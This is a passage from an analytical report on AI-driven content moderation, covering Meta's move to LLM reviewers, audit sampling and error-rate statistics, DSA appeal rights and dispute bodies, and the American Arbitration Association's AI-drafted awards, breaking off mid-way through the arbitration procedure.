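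Meta told the newspaper that, in tests since March, its LLMs had made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Such an average can hide worse results for some users. Suppose human reviewers err in 5% of cases in every language, while an AI system errs in 4% of cases in the languages that make up 90% of the work and in 7.5% of cases in the other languages. The AI system would make 13% fewer errors overall, but speakers of those other languages would face 50% more.

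It is also unclear which model the 13% applies to. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, a spokesperson gave the same two percentages in reply to a Guardian report. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that nobody has independently verified these figures, and that the published accounts don't explain what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered.

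The Guardian's report drew on anonymous Meta employees. According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, and one employee tried to discuss a problem with a team and learned that it no longer existed. The employees said the cuts affected full-time specialists who handled complex cases as well as low-paid contractors. They also said AI often removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. Meta rejected allegations of political bias and said users could appeal.

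Outside counts give the employees a little support. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, according to Infobae, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That is about five times as many per month. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) gives 657 for Meta, but Infobae reports that figure as the total for all platforms. Both figures include only cases that Repro Uncensored could document, and an organisation will hear of more cases as it becomes better known. The counts also don't show that AI made the decisions or that the decisions were wrong.

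TikTok has also been cutting jobs, including 300 in Dublin after earlier cuts in Singapore, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Software made 94.1% of its EU removals in early 2026 without human review, so in one respect TikTok was already more automated than Meta plans to be. Further staff cuts can't raise that share much. They are more likely to affect the remaining cases, appeals, and the checks behind TikTok's claim that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct.

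### The case for replacement

One advantage of replacing reviewers with AI is speed. Software can decide immediately, whereas a post that violates the rules may get most of its views while it waits for a human reviewer.

An AI system can also be more consistent than thousands of reviewers who interpret a rule differently. But it repeats its mistakes consistently too, so if it misclassifies a slang term, it can remove the term across the platform rather than in one reviewer's queue. Once somebody notices the mistake, a single correction can fix all later decisions, which is much easier than retraining a workforce.

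Meta's shift could save it billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times, though Meta denies that cost is the reason. Cheaper review can also benefit users. Under the earlier cost rule, with a review price of 1 and an error rate of 5%, posts with a 13% to 71% chance of violating were worth reviewing. If an LLM with the same error rate reviews posts for a tenth of the price, that range widens to 4% to 89%, and many posts that no reviewer had time for would get a second check.

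The work also harms the people who do it. Former moderators at Meta's contractors in Kenya, some of whom took legal action, described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems. They earned $1.50 an hour for viewing extremely graphic images, according to Știrile ProTV. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), lists sparing reviewers such material among the plan's potential benefits.

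AI doesn't remove this burden altogether, because people label the examples it learns from. RMIT cites a 2023 Time investigation, which found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for labelling extreme content used to train an early ChatGPT model. Losing the work also harms annotators. More than 1,000 in Kenya lost their jobs when Meta abruptly ended a major contract in February 2026.

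### Tests of LLMs against people

Independent tests are less favourable to AI than Meta's averages. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared professional reviewers with multimodal LLMs, which can process images as well as text. They were tested on brand safety, or identifying content that advertisers don't want to appear beside. The reviewers were more accurate overall, particularly when judgments depended on context, but Google's Gemini models matched or exceeded their recall in two categories, one of them content concerning children. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but the difference between categories is a reason to replace reviewers one rule at a time, if at all.

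An LLM may also fail to follow a rule even when given its full text. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares giving models a platform's written policy with teaching them through examples. Adding the policy's rationale and enforcement details did not close the performance gap. Where models did reach parity, open-weight models took more than six times as long, and the most advanced models needed about three times the cost and time. A platform that rewrites a rule therefore can't assume its model will apply the new version correctly.

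Rules about slurs are especially difficult because the same word can be an insult or a term that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether moderation models recognise reclaimed uses. WildGuard, a model built to detect unsafe text, was 37% accurate and scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall, because it correctly identified practically no reclaimed uses. Other models identified them reasonably well on average but still tended to treat them as hateful or toxic. A platform using such a model would punish members of the group that its rule is meant to protect.

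There is less evidence on error rates by language. EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) cites a leaked Meta document saying that the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were wrong, since otherwise Meta would have deleted about three-quarters of ordinary Arabic posts. The software was older than today's LLMs, so the figure doesn't describe Meta's current systems. Meta says those systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously, but it has published no error rate for any of these languages.

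A test that treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct also can't show that AI does better than the reviewers. Showing this requires someone else to decide who was right when the two disagree.

### Auditing removals

A company that stops reviewing most decisions can still estimate how many are wrong. It draws a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed, and has people judge the posts again under the rule that applied when each was removed. At least two people judge each post separately, and another person decides if they disagree.

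The judges shouldn't know what the system decided, because that could anchor their own decisions. If the sample contains only removed posts, they can guess what the system decided, so it should also include posts that stayed up.

The number of posts the judges need to check depends on what the company wants to know. Suppose they find no errors in 3,000 removals. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000. At p = 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below roughly 0.1%. More generally, after n decisions without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

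To measure an error rate that isn't zero, the company can use the standard formula for sample size, where E is the acceptable margin of error:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Estimating a rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point takes a sample of about 3,000 decisions. Estimating it to within a quarter of a point takes about 12,000. These sample sizes are almost the same whether the platform removes a million posts or a billion, so even a small company can need a sample this large.

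The calculation assumes that the judges are right. If 2% of removals are wrong and a single judge misjudges 5% of posts, the measured error rate will be about 6.8%, because the judge wrongly objects to many correct removals. With two judges and a tiebreaker, all equally accurate and independent, the measured rate is about 2.7%. The third judge is needed for fewer than one post in ten, so each post takes about 2.1 judgments on average.

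Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar procedure. The company samples removed content in several languages and gives its estimate as a range with 95% confidence. Two people "may" judge a post, with a third to break ties, but Meta doesn't say how often it uses a second judge.

### Finding what the system missed

Missed violations are much harder to measure because they are rare among the posts left up. On the invented platform with 10 million posts a day and reviewers who make no mistakes, 2,500 violations stay up each day. That is 0.025% of the posts left up, so an auditor has to sample about 40,000 of them to expect ten violations. At one minute per post, judging each one once takes 667 hours, compared with 50 hours for 3,000 removals.

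Even if the auditor finds exactly ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.012% to 0.046%. Estimating it to within about a fifth of its value would take a sample of more than 380,000 posts.

Because Meta measures prevalence by views, it samples views rather than posts. For some very rare violations, Meta can give only an upper limit. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. A random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would support that limit, which would still allow 40 million views of propaganda in every 100 billion. Meta's measure also leaves out private conversations.

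An auditor can find more violations by sampling suspicious posts more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and with the risk score from Pinterest's safety models. To keep this from skewing its estimate of prevalence, the company gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be selected. Posts with low scores still have a small chance of selection, so the estimate covers them too.

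The method works best for violations that the software gave relatively high risk scores, and it helps little with the model's most confident errors. Suppose the 1% of left-up posts with the highest scores contain 1,000 of the invented platform's 2,500 missed violations. Reviewers would find about ten violations in a sample of 1,000 of these posts, but they would have to check roughly 66,000 of the remaining posts to find ten.

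### Sampling by language and harm

A simple random sample can also miss problems in a language that accounts for few of the decisions. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the decisions into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. The table uses invented figures for an audit of 3,000 removals, with margins of error at 95% confidence.

| | Share of removals | True error rate | Margin in a simple random sample | Margin with 1,000 from each language |
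|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 80% | 2% | ±0.6 points | ±0.9 points |
| Language B | 15% | 4% | ±1.8 points | ±1.2 points |
| Language C | 5% | 20% | ±6.4 points | ±2.5 points |
| All removals | 100% | 3.2% | ±0.6 points | ±0.7 points |

The stratified sample gives a much better estimate for language C and only a slightly worse one overall. To get the overall rate, the auditor has to weight each language by its share of removals. Without this weighting, the stratified sample would give 8.7% instead of 3.2%.

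Auditors can also stratify the sample by type of harm. If they sample 1,000 removals made under each rule, a high error rate for threats can't be hidden by millions of correct spam removals. But the most severe categories then make up a larger share of the sample, so a small audit team may see more traumatic material per hour than ordinary reviewers do.

Even a detailed audit takes far less work than routine review. Checking 3,000 removals in each of 20 languages and 40,000 left-up posts in total, at 2.1 judgments per post, would take the invented platform about 3,500 hours a month. Reviewing its whole band takes about 55,000. A company that saves money by replacing reviewers can therefore afford to measure the result. But the audit corrects only the errors in its sample, so it doesn't protect individual users the way routine review did.

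### When an LLM judges the sample

Companies have started to automate the audit as well. At Pinterest, an LLM labels the daily sample. Dobi and colleagues report that this method is about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than using people alone, with decisions of comparable quality. Before launching a measurement for a new rule, Pinterest compares the LLM's results with the majority vote of three people.

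When violations are rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort measured prevalence. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 views in a sample are of violating posts. An LLM that recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content will flag 90 of the violating views and about 100 harmless ones. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%, almost twice the true 0.1%.

If the auditor knows the LLM's recall r and false-positive rate f, a standard correction recovers the true prevalence:

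true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The correction depends on an accurate value of f, the share of harmless items that the LLM flags. If the auditor believes f is 0.05% when it is 0.1%, the corrected result is still about 0.16%. Even if people check 3,000 harmless items and find that the LLM flagged none, f could be as high as 0.1%. Automated measurement therefore still needs thousands of careful human judgments for each rule, and new ones whenever the model changes.

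A more serious danger is that the auditing model may share the enforcement model's blind spots. If both classify a coded threat as harmless, the platform leaves it up and the audit marks that decision correct. Having the same model audit more decisions won't reveal the error. To catch such errors, people have to judge part of the sample without seeing either model's answer.

Meta reports that adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and attributes the fall to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement. In March, though, Meta said its next reports would also use AI tools to help measure prevalence. The fall could be real, but readers can't tell how much of it came from a change in measurement. Meta could settle this by having people label samples from both periods in the same way.

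### What limits an audit

Every error rate depends on a standard of correctness, and experts often disagree about borderline posts. A tiebreaker settles the verdict on those posts but doesn't make the rule clearer. Publishing the error rate together with the share of posts on which the first two judges disagreed would be more informative. If they disagreed on 10% of posts, a reported fall in errors from 4% to 3% might mean little.

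The standard for labeling posts can also change. In 2025, Meta's new reviewer training and workflows raised its measured prevalence of violent content. When a company changes its training or rules, it can have judges label the same posts under both the old and new versions, which separates the effect of the new standard from changes in what users post.

Offenders adapt to enforcement, so an audit from last month may not describe this month's errors. Meta considers AI well suited to areas where offenders change tactics quickly, while *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that LLMs judge current language by a distorted picture of past usage. Both views can be partly right, because a platform can give a model a new instruction faster than it can retrain thousands of people, but somebody first has to notice that the old instruction no longer works.

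That becomes harder as reviewers leave. Meta trains its LLMs on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder. If AI handles 90% of the requests, reviewers produce a tenth as many new labels, mostly from unusual cases. Systems that compare new posts with past decisions also depend on reviewers' labels. *Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes such a system, acknowledges that its performance depends on accurate, balanced and recent examples. A random audit sample can supply some of these examples, but the company should keep part of the sample out of training so that it can test the next model on posts the model has not learned from.

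### The error rates that platforms publish

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These figures are hard to compare, even within one company. For example, Facebook's precision under the DSA was 96%, while the figure in Meta's worldwide report was more than 90%. The difference doesn't show that software is more accurate than people, because the worldwide figure also includes reviewers' decisions and covers more countries.

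The mix of content can change the result just as much. Suppose a platform removes one million posts for spam with 99.9% precision and 100,000 posts for hate speech with 80% precision. Its overall precision is 98.1%, even though one in five of its hate speech removals is wrong. A competitor that uses the same software but reports spam separately would look much worse.

Platforms may also define an error differently. If 50 of 1,000 removals are wrong but only ten of the affected users appeal successfully, a company that defines errors as reversals will report a 1% error rate, while an audit would find 5%.

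Aswad and colleagues want Meta to audit its models regularly and publish test results showing how they perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Outsiders could check these results only if Meta also published the size of each sample, the error rates by language and rule, and how often its judges disagreed.

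## Appeals against moderation decisions and the right to a human

An audit corrects only the errors in its sample, so anyone affected by an error outside it has to appeal. Suppose the platform removes the Lisbon video as incitement, and the uploader says he was only asking witnesses to come forward. The DSA gives him several ways to contest the decision, and he doesn't have to try them in order.

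| Stage | Who decides | Must a person take part? | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and notice | The platform | No, but the notice must disclose automation | – |
| Internal complaint | The platform | Yes, though the law doesn't say how much | It is the platform's own decision |
| Outside dispute body | A certified private organisation | No explicit rule | No |
| Court | A judge | Yes | Yes |

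### From the notice to the court

Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to send the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must explain what the platform restricted and for how long, which facts it relied on, which rule or law the post broke, and how to appeal. It must also disclose whether the platform used automated means to find the post or to decide on it. A statement can include most of this and still be of little use if, for example, the only reason it gives is the incitement rule. The uploader then can't tell whether the problem was the beating, the street name or the invitation to visit, so he doesn't know what to dispute.

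He then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20 gives the same right to people who reported a post that the platform left up, so the attacker could complain if the video stayed online. The platform must answer with reasons and reverse its decision if the complaint is justified. But HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found incomplete replies, missing reference numbers and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure.

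If the platform rejects his complaint, the uploader can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. He can also sue at any stage. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* presents the outside bodies as a faster and cheaper alternative to the courts. Few people would pay a lawyer to recover one video, so for most users the internal complaint and the dispute body are the only realistic options.

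### What "not solely" demands

The DSA requires human involvement most clearly in Article 20(6), which says platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely" by automated means (text reproduced online by the law firm Hannes Snellman). An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this seems to let staff supervise the complaint system as a whole without examining every complaint. Recital 58 calls for human review where platforms use automated means, but this can also be read as review of the system.

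The wording of Article 20(6) weakens this argument. It requires that decisions be taken under human supervision and not solely by automated means. If supervising the software were enough to meet both conditions, the words "not solely" would add nothing. It is more natural to read the article as requiring a person to contribute something to each decision, though the text doesn't specify how much.

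Suppose software recommends rejecting the Lisbon complaint and a qualified employee clicks "approve" after five seconds. In the narrowest sense, the decision wasn't fully automated, because a person approved it. But the employee can't have watched a forty-two-second video in that time, let alone considered the uploader's explanation, so the decision was based entirely on what the software produced. If that click satisfies Article 20(6), the article has the same loophole that Green found in other rules against "solely" automated decisions.

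A quick review can still be a proper one, since an experienced moderator can recognise a link to a fake bank in five seconds. Better evidence is whether reviewers open the post and the complaint, have the knowledge and authority to reverse decisions, and sometimes do so. A platform can find out from its activity logs and by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

European courts have had more practice with a similar phrase in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention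 and contest the result. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to account closures. Uber had deactivated several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and the company said its staff had been involved. The court was not convinced that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

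In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to a company that doesn't formally make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both companies could have avoided Article 22, since the agency didn't grant loans and a person at the lender signed the refusal.

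By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation that appeal reviewers nearly always follow would be the real decision, even if a person spent five seconds clicking to confirm it. This is an argument by analogy, because the Court was interpreting the GDPR and the two steps in its case took place in different companies. High agreement alone is also weak evidence that reviewers aren't using their own judgment, since careful reviewers would seldom overrule an accurate system.

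The two laws also protect people at different stages. Article 22 can apply to the original penalty, but only if its effects are significant, which a court is more likely to accept for a closed business account than for a deleted comment. Article 20(6) covers both cases, but only after the user complains.

### Enforcement so far

Recent rulings and enforcement have focused on what users can find out and submit. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision about them was reached. A platform whose automated decisions fall under Article 22 may therefore have to tell users more than the name of the rule it applied.

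In October 2025, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta under the DSA, objecting that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. That limits even a careful human reviewer, who would see the Lisbon video again but not the uploader's reason for posting it. The Commission also found the tools for reporting illegal content needlessly burdensome, according to the American Society of International Law. Preliminary findings don't establish a breach, and Meta could respond to them.

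In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, over misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The case did not test how much human attention a complaint must receive. In January 2026, the European Parliament's written question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the Commission how it enforces the ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means.

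### The outside dispute bodies

Article 21 of the DSA created a market of private dispute bodies. Eleven were certified by September 2026 (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). All are currently free for users, and the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. Two of the best known are User Rights in Berlin and Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin.

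At Appeals Centre Europe, case reviewers decide whether the platform correctly applied its own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. Specialists in a country or policy area take the harder cases. *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025), by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes automated tools for translating text and speech and for reading text in images. The regulator expects the centre to check the quality of these translations and to hire human translators when it is inadequate. The centre says its expert team makes the decisions. However, the conditions for certification contain no equivalent of Article 20(6), so the law seems to require human involvement more clearly in a platform's own review than in the independent body's.

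The centre's independence also needed explaining, because its initial funding came from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta set up, and its three founding directors were trustees of that trust. Three new directors have since joined, and the regulator was satisfied that Meta has no control over the centre's decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that the bodies' fees reward quantity rather than quality, and they call for research before the flaw becomes fatal. The concern is reasonable, because users choose the body, and one with a reputation for siding with them could attract more cases and more fees. At Appeals Centre Europe, fees may not exceed costs, and reviewers' pay doesn't depend on the number of cases or their outcome. These safeguards limit the profit from deciding in a user's favour, although they don't remove an organisation's interest in growing.

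The bodies' decisions aren't binding. An arbitral award is binding because both sides agreed to let the arbitrator decide, but a platform makes no such agreement with the Lisbon uploader. He chooses the body, and the law requires the platform to take part in good faith, but either side can still go to court. Making the decisions binding would force platforms to accept rulings from a private body their opponent chose.

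### What happens to the cases

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It overturned 74% of the platform decisions it could review, up from 59% in its previous report, which covered an overlapping period.

That percentage leaves out most of the decisions. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* reports that the centre decided more than 16,800 disputes but saw the content in fewer than 5,000. In another 10,000, the platform sent nothing, so the centre found for the user by default. In the remaining 1,950, it found for the platform because the dispute fell outside Article 21. If the defaults counted as reversals, users would have won about 82% of all decisions, even though no reviewer saw the content in most of them.

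The chance of a real review depends heavily on the type of dispute. Figures from Appeals Centre Europe for April 2025 to March 2026 show the pattern:

| Type of dispute | Decisions | With the content reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | More than 3,200 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

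Posts that are still online are the easiest to review, because the centre can open the link if the platform doesn't respond within 30 days. For removed posts and suspended accounts, the centre depends on the platform's response. Review by someone outside the company is therefore least likely for the people with the most to lose, those whose posts were removed or accounts suspended.

For suspensions, the centre asks for the last post that led to the penalty, but platforms had closed most of these accounts for breaking account rules, such as a ban on fake profiles. In such cases there may be no single post to send. Platforms sometimes sent the text of the user's profile instead, which the centre found of little use.

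Google sent only two of the more than 850 items that the centre requested in the year to September 2026. In October 2025, YouTube had argued that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive user data, according to The Sun Malaysia. YouTube and the centre have since finalised a data-sharing agreement, so this objection no longer explains much. Because Google sent so few items, the centre's 93% overturn rate for YouTube must come almost entirely from content that was still online, and it provides hardly any evidence about YouTube's removals.

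*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and declared 4,281 inadmissible. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation services. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, compared with 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In disputes where the platform was supposed to supply the restricted content, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on the fact that information was missing, and nearly all of these favoured the user.

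A favourable recommendation helps a user only if the platform follows it. By User Rights' calculation, the final outcome matched its recommendation about 90% of the time for TikTok and 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. On the stricter measure of how often complainants got what they wanted, the rate was 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and less than 7% for Meta.

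Appeals Centre Europe has no comparable figures because platforms don't consistently report what they do with its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in hate speech disputes brought by three civil society organisations, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. But some complaints do succeed. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of an artistic nude that complied with Meta's rules, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

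### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Even if 74% of the reviewed decisions were wrong, platforms may still get most of their decisions right, because users may be more likely to appeal wrong decisions than correct ones. Suppose Platform A removes one million posts, 5% of them wrongly. One in ten users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Platform B makes far fewer mistakes, but its users also file fewer appeals against correct removals. Reviewers at both platforms decide every appeal correctly.

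| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 (5%) | 10,000 (1%) |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 5,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 9,500 (1%) | 990 (0.1%) |
| Overturn rate | 34% | 50% |

Platform B has the higher overturn rate, although its error rate is one-fifth of the other platform's. At both platforms, 90% of wrongful removals stay in place because nobody appeals them.

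The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the error rate from the overturn rate. The odds that a decision was wrong equal the odds that an appeal overturns it, divided by how many times more likely wrongly treated users are to appeal than correctly treated ones. In the DSA's first two years, platforms in the EU reversed their decisions in 30% of internal complaints. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, 30% of the original decisions were wrong. If wrongly treated users were ten times as likely to appeal, the error rate was about 4%, and if fifty times as likely, it was below 1%. Platforms don't publish this ratio, but a random audit that also recorded who appealed would reveal it.

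For the same reason, a change in the rate may not mean a change in accuracy. According to Maynard, platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million internal complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. That is higher than 30%, but the two figures may cover different companies, and Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

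Cases that reach the outside bodies are even less representative. The three civil society organisations brought about half of the disputes Appeals Centre Europe reviewed in the year to March 2026 over content that platforms had left up. Organisations that specialise in hate speech can pick clear violations, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. In another batch, about racist comments after a football match, it sided with the complainant in all 20 cases it had reviewed.

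Early settlements have the opposite effect. Before User Rights examines a dispute, it invites the platform to reconsider, and 35.8% of its completed cases were settled this way. If platforms concede their most obvious mistakes at this point, the cases left for a full review are harder, and the overturn rate on the merits understates how many complaints were justified.

The rates are still useful for finding problems. The centre found that reported scam content broke the platforms' rules in 86% of about 1,000 cases. This shows that complaining to the platform often failed to get a clear violation removed, though it doesn't show that platforms leave up 86% of scams.

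### The mistaken bans of 2025

In mid-2025, many Instagram and Facebook users reported that Meta had closed their accounts for violations they had not committed. Some were accused of breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation. By July, more than 100 people had contacted the BBC about wrongful bans, and over 27,000 had signed a petition that blamed Meta's AI moderation and an inadequate appeal process. Neither number measures how many bans were wrong, and users could not tell whether software alone had made the decision.

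Meta acknowledged a technical error that had affected some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with account closures. It still reinstated three people soon after the BBC raised their cases with its press office, including some who had already appealed without success. The speed of the reversals suggests that people at Meta could recognise the mistakes once they looked at the cases, and that no one had looked during the ordinary appeals.

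Some users also tried to reach a person by paying for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, but said it didn't help. In the EU, Article 12 of the DSA requires platforms to offer users a channel of communication that doesn't rely solely on automated tools (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*). This guarantees contact but not a new decision, and users outside the EU couldn't rely on it.

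In June 2025, Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over suspended accounts, which quickly became its largest category. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions up to March 2026. The centre has since noted some improvement. In one case it later decided, Meta had banned an Instagram shop in Italy for selling counterfeits, but the shop appeared to be real and its goods authentic.

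A default decision does little for such a business. The shop's owner would receive a decision in their favour, but it would not be based on the evidence and Meta would be free to ignore it.

In December 2025, Meta introduced a central support page for Facebook and Instagram, with an AI assistant for account problems. This may help people who have lost a password, but it doesn't by itself give a banned user a human decision. More relevantly, Meta promised in March 2026 that people will make the final decision on appeals against account closures. Whether this would have prevented the failures of 2025 depends on what those people see. If they see only the software's verdict and a button, they will again be deciding appeals with a five-second click.

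### Can human appeals scale?

Platforms can't have people check every removal, but the published volumes suggest they could have people check every appeal. At two minutes each, the 45.3 million complaints that platforms decided in half a year would take about 1.5 million hours to review. A reviewer who judges cases six hours a day for 125 working days provides 750 hours, so about 2,000 reviewers could handle all of them. Five-minute reviews would require about 5,000. TikTok alone reported 3,738 moderators for the EU.

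The estimate leaves out training, management and the difficulty of matching reviewers to languages. Users would also appeal more often if they expected appeals to work. Still, companies of this size could review the present number of complaints in the EU, and whether they do depends on cost and priorities.

AI could reduce reviewers' work by reviewing appeals first. In the least risky version, it restores posts that the platform clearly removed by mistake and sends all other appeals to a person. Suppose it recognises 60% of the justified appeals at Platform A and wrongly grants 1% of the rest. It would settle 3,095 of the 14,500 appeals, which saves only 21% of the reviewers' work because most appeals are unfounded. Letting it reject appeals as well would save far more work, but about 2,000 users with a justified appeal would lose without a person reviewing their case.

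A model that made the original mistake is likely to repeat it on appeal, so the first reviewer of the appeal should be a different system or at least have new evidence, such as the user's explanation. Article 20(6) doesn't distinguish between granting and rejecting a complaint. Read strictly, it requires a person even when a post is restored automatically. The user who gets the post back would have little reason to object to automatic restoration, but someone who had reported the post might.

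Another option is to have people review only severe penalties. This fits the GDPR, which protects people against automated decisions with significant effects, better than the DSA, which makes no exception for complaints about minor decisions. Severity is also hard to judge one decision at a time, because platforms often close accounts after a series of small violations. If software alone decided the first four and a person reviews only the fifth, the account may be closed because of four mistakes that nobody checked. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to check the earlier decisions too.

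The Oversight Board takes a third approach by selecting a small number of cases that raise wider questions. Unlike those of the dispute bodies under Article 21, its decisions on whether a particular post stays up are binding on Meta. Its broader recommendations are not, but they can affect people who never appealed. For example, Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* credits the Board's guidance with more specific notices to users whose content Meta removes after a government reports it as illegal. The share of affected users who receive a notice rose on both Facebook and Instagram over a year and is approaching 100% for content restricted under local law.

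The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, with "implementation or progress" on 74%. The Board requires Meta to prove that it has implemented a recommendation, but the 74% also includes recommendations still in progress. The Board chooses which cases it hears, so a user with an ordinary complaint can't rely on it for an appeal. The cases it selects can improve the rules and notices that other appeals depend on, but they can't replace those appeals.

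## How an AI-drafted arbitration award is reviewed

A platform can restore a video months after removing it, but an arbitrator who has signed an award can usually correct only clerical or arithmetic errors in it. People therefore have to catch nearly every mistake before the arbitrator signs. The procedure of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the ICDR, shows when they can do so.

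Suppose a steel subcontractor claims $80,000 for extra beams. The contract requires written notice of extra work within seven days, but the subcontractor gave it on the twelfth day. The subcontractor relies on an email from the main contractor's site manager telling it to go ahead and leave the paperwork for later.

### From consent to signature

Both firms must first agree to the procedure, in their contract or after the dispute has begun. If the contractor refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a dispute that already falls under an AAA arbitration clause goes to ordinary arbitration. Under the AAA's current rules, the parties accept that the AI system makes a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The original rules of November 2025 didn't list "revising", but they already let the arbitrator rewrite any part of the draft. Consent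 protects a party from an unwanted procedure if the party knows what it is choosing. Until a software update in July 2026, the filing screen selected a binding award by default, according to the AAA's *Release Notes*. Users now have to choose between a binding and an advisory award.

The parties then file their arguments and evidence in turn, with ten business days for each submission. Each side can point out errors in the other's case, such as a wrong date or an invoice that the contractor has already paid. The system writes a description of each exhibit, which the party can edit, so the party may notice if the system has misread an invoice. But the AI system and the arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit, and the rules include no stage for the arbitrator to question the parties. If the subcontractor forgets to upload the site manager's email, nobody else is likely to find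 it. If the contractor files nothing, the case goes ahead with nobody to point out weaknesses in the claim.

The system also draws up a conflict checklist from the parties' details. The parties review and confirm it, adding any parent company or former business partner that the system missed. The system then picks an arbitrator, who must disclose any ties to the parties. These checks can reveal bias, but they can't show whether the arbitrator is careless, since the parties don't learn how thoroughly that person reviewed earlier drafts. The rules don't specify whether the appointment comes before or after the case summary. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) places it before, while Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, places it after.

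Next, the system summarises the case, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues. If the summary dates the notice to the twenty-first day or leaves out the email, the subcontractor can say so in its comments. This stage works best for errors about what a party filed, because each party knows its own file and has a reason to correct mistakes about it. The system must now wait for the parties' comments before it prepares the draft award, whereas the original rules allowed it to start as soon as the submission period had ended.

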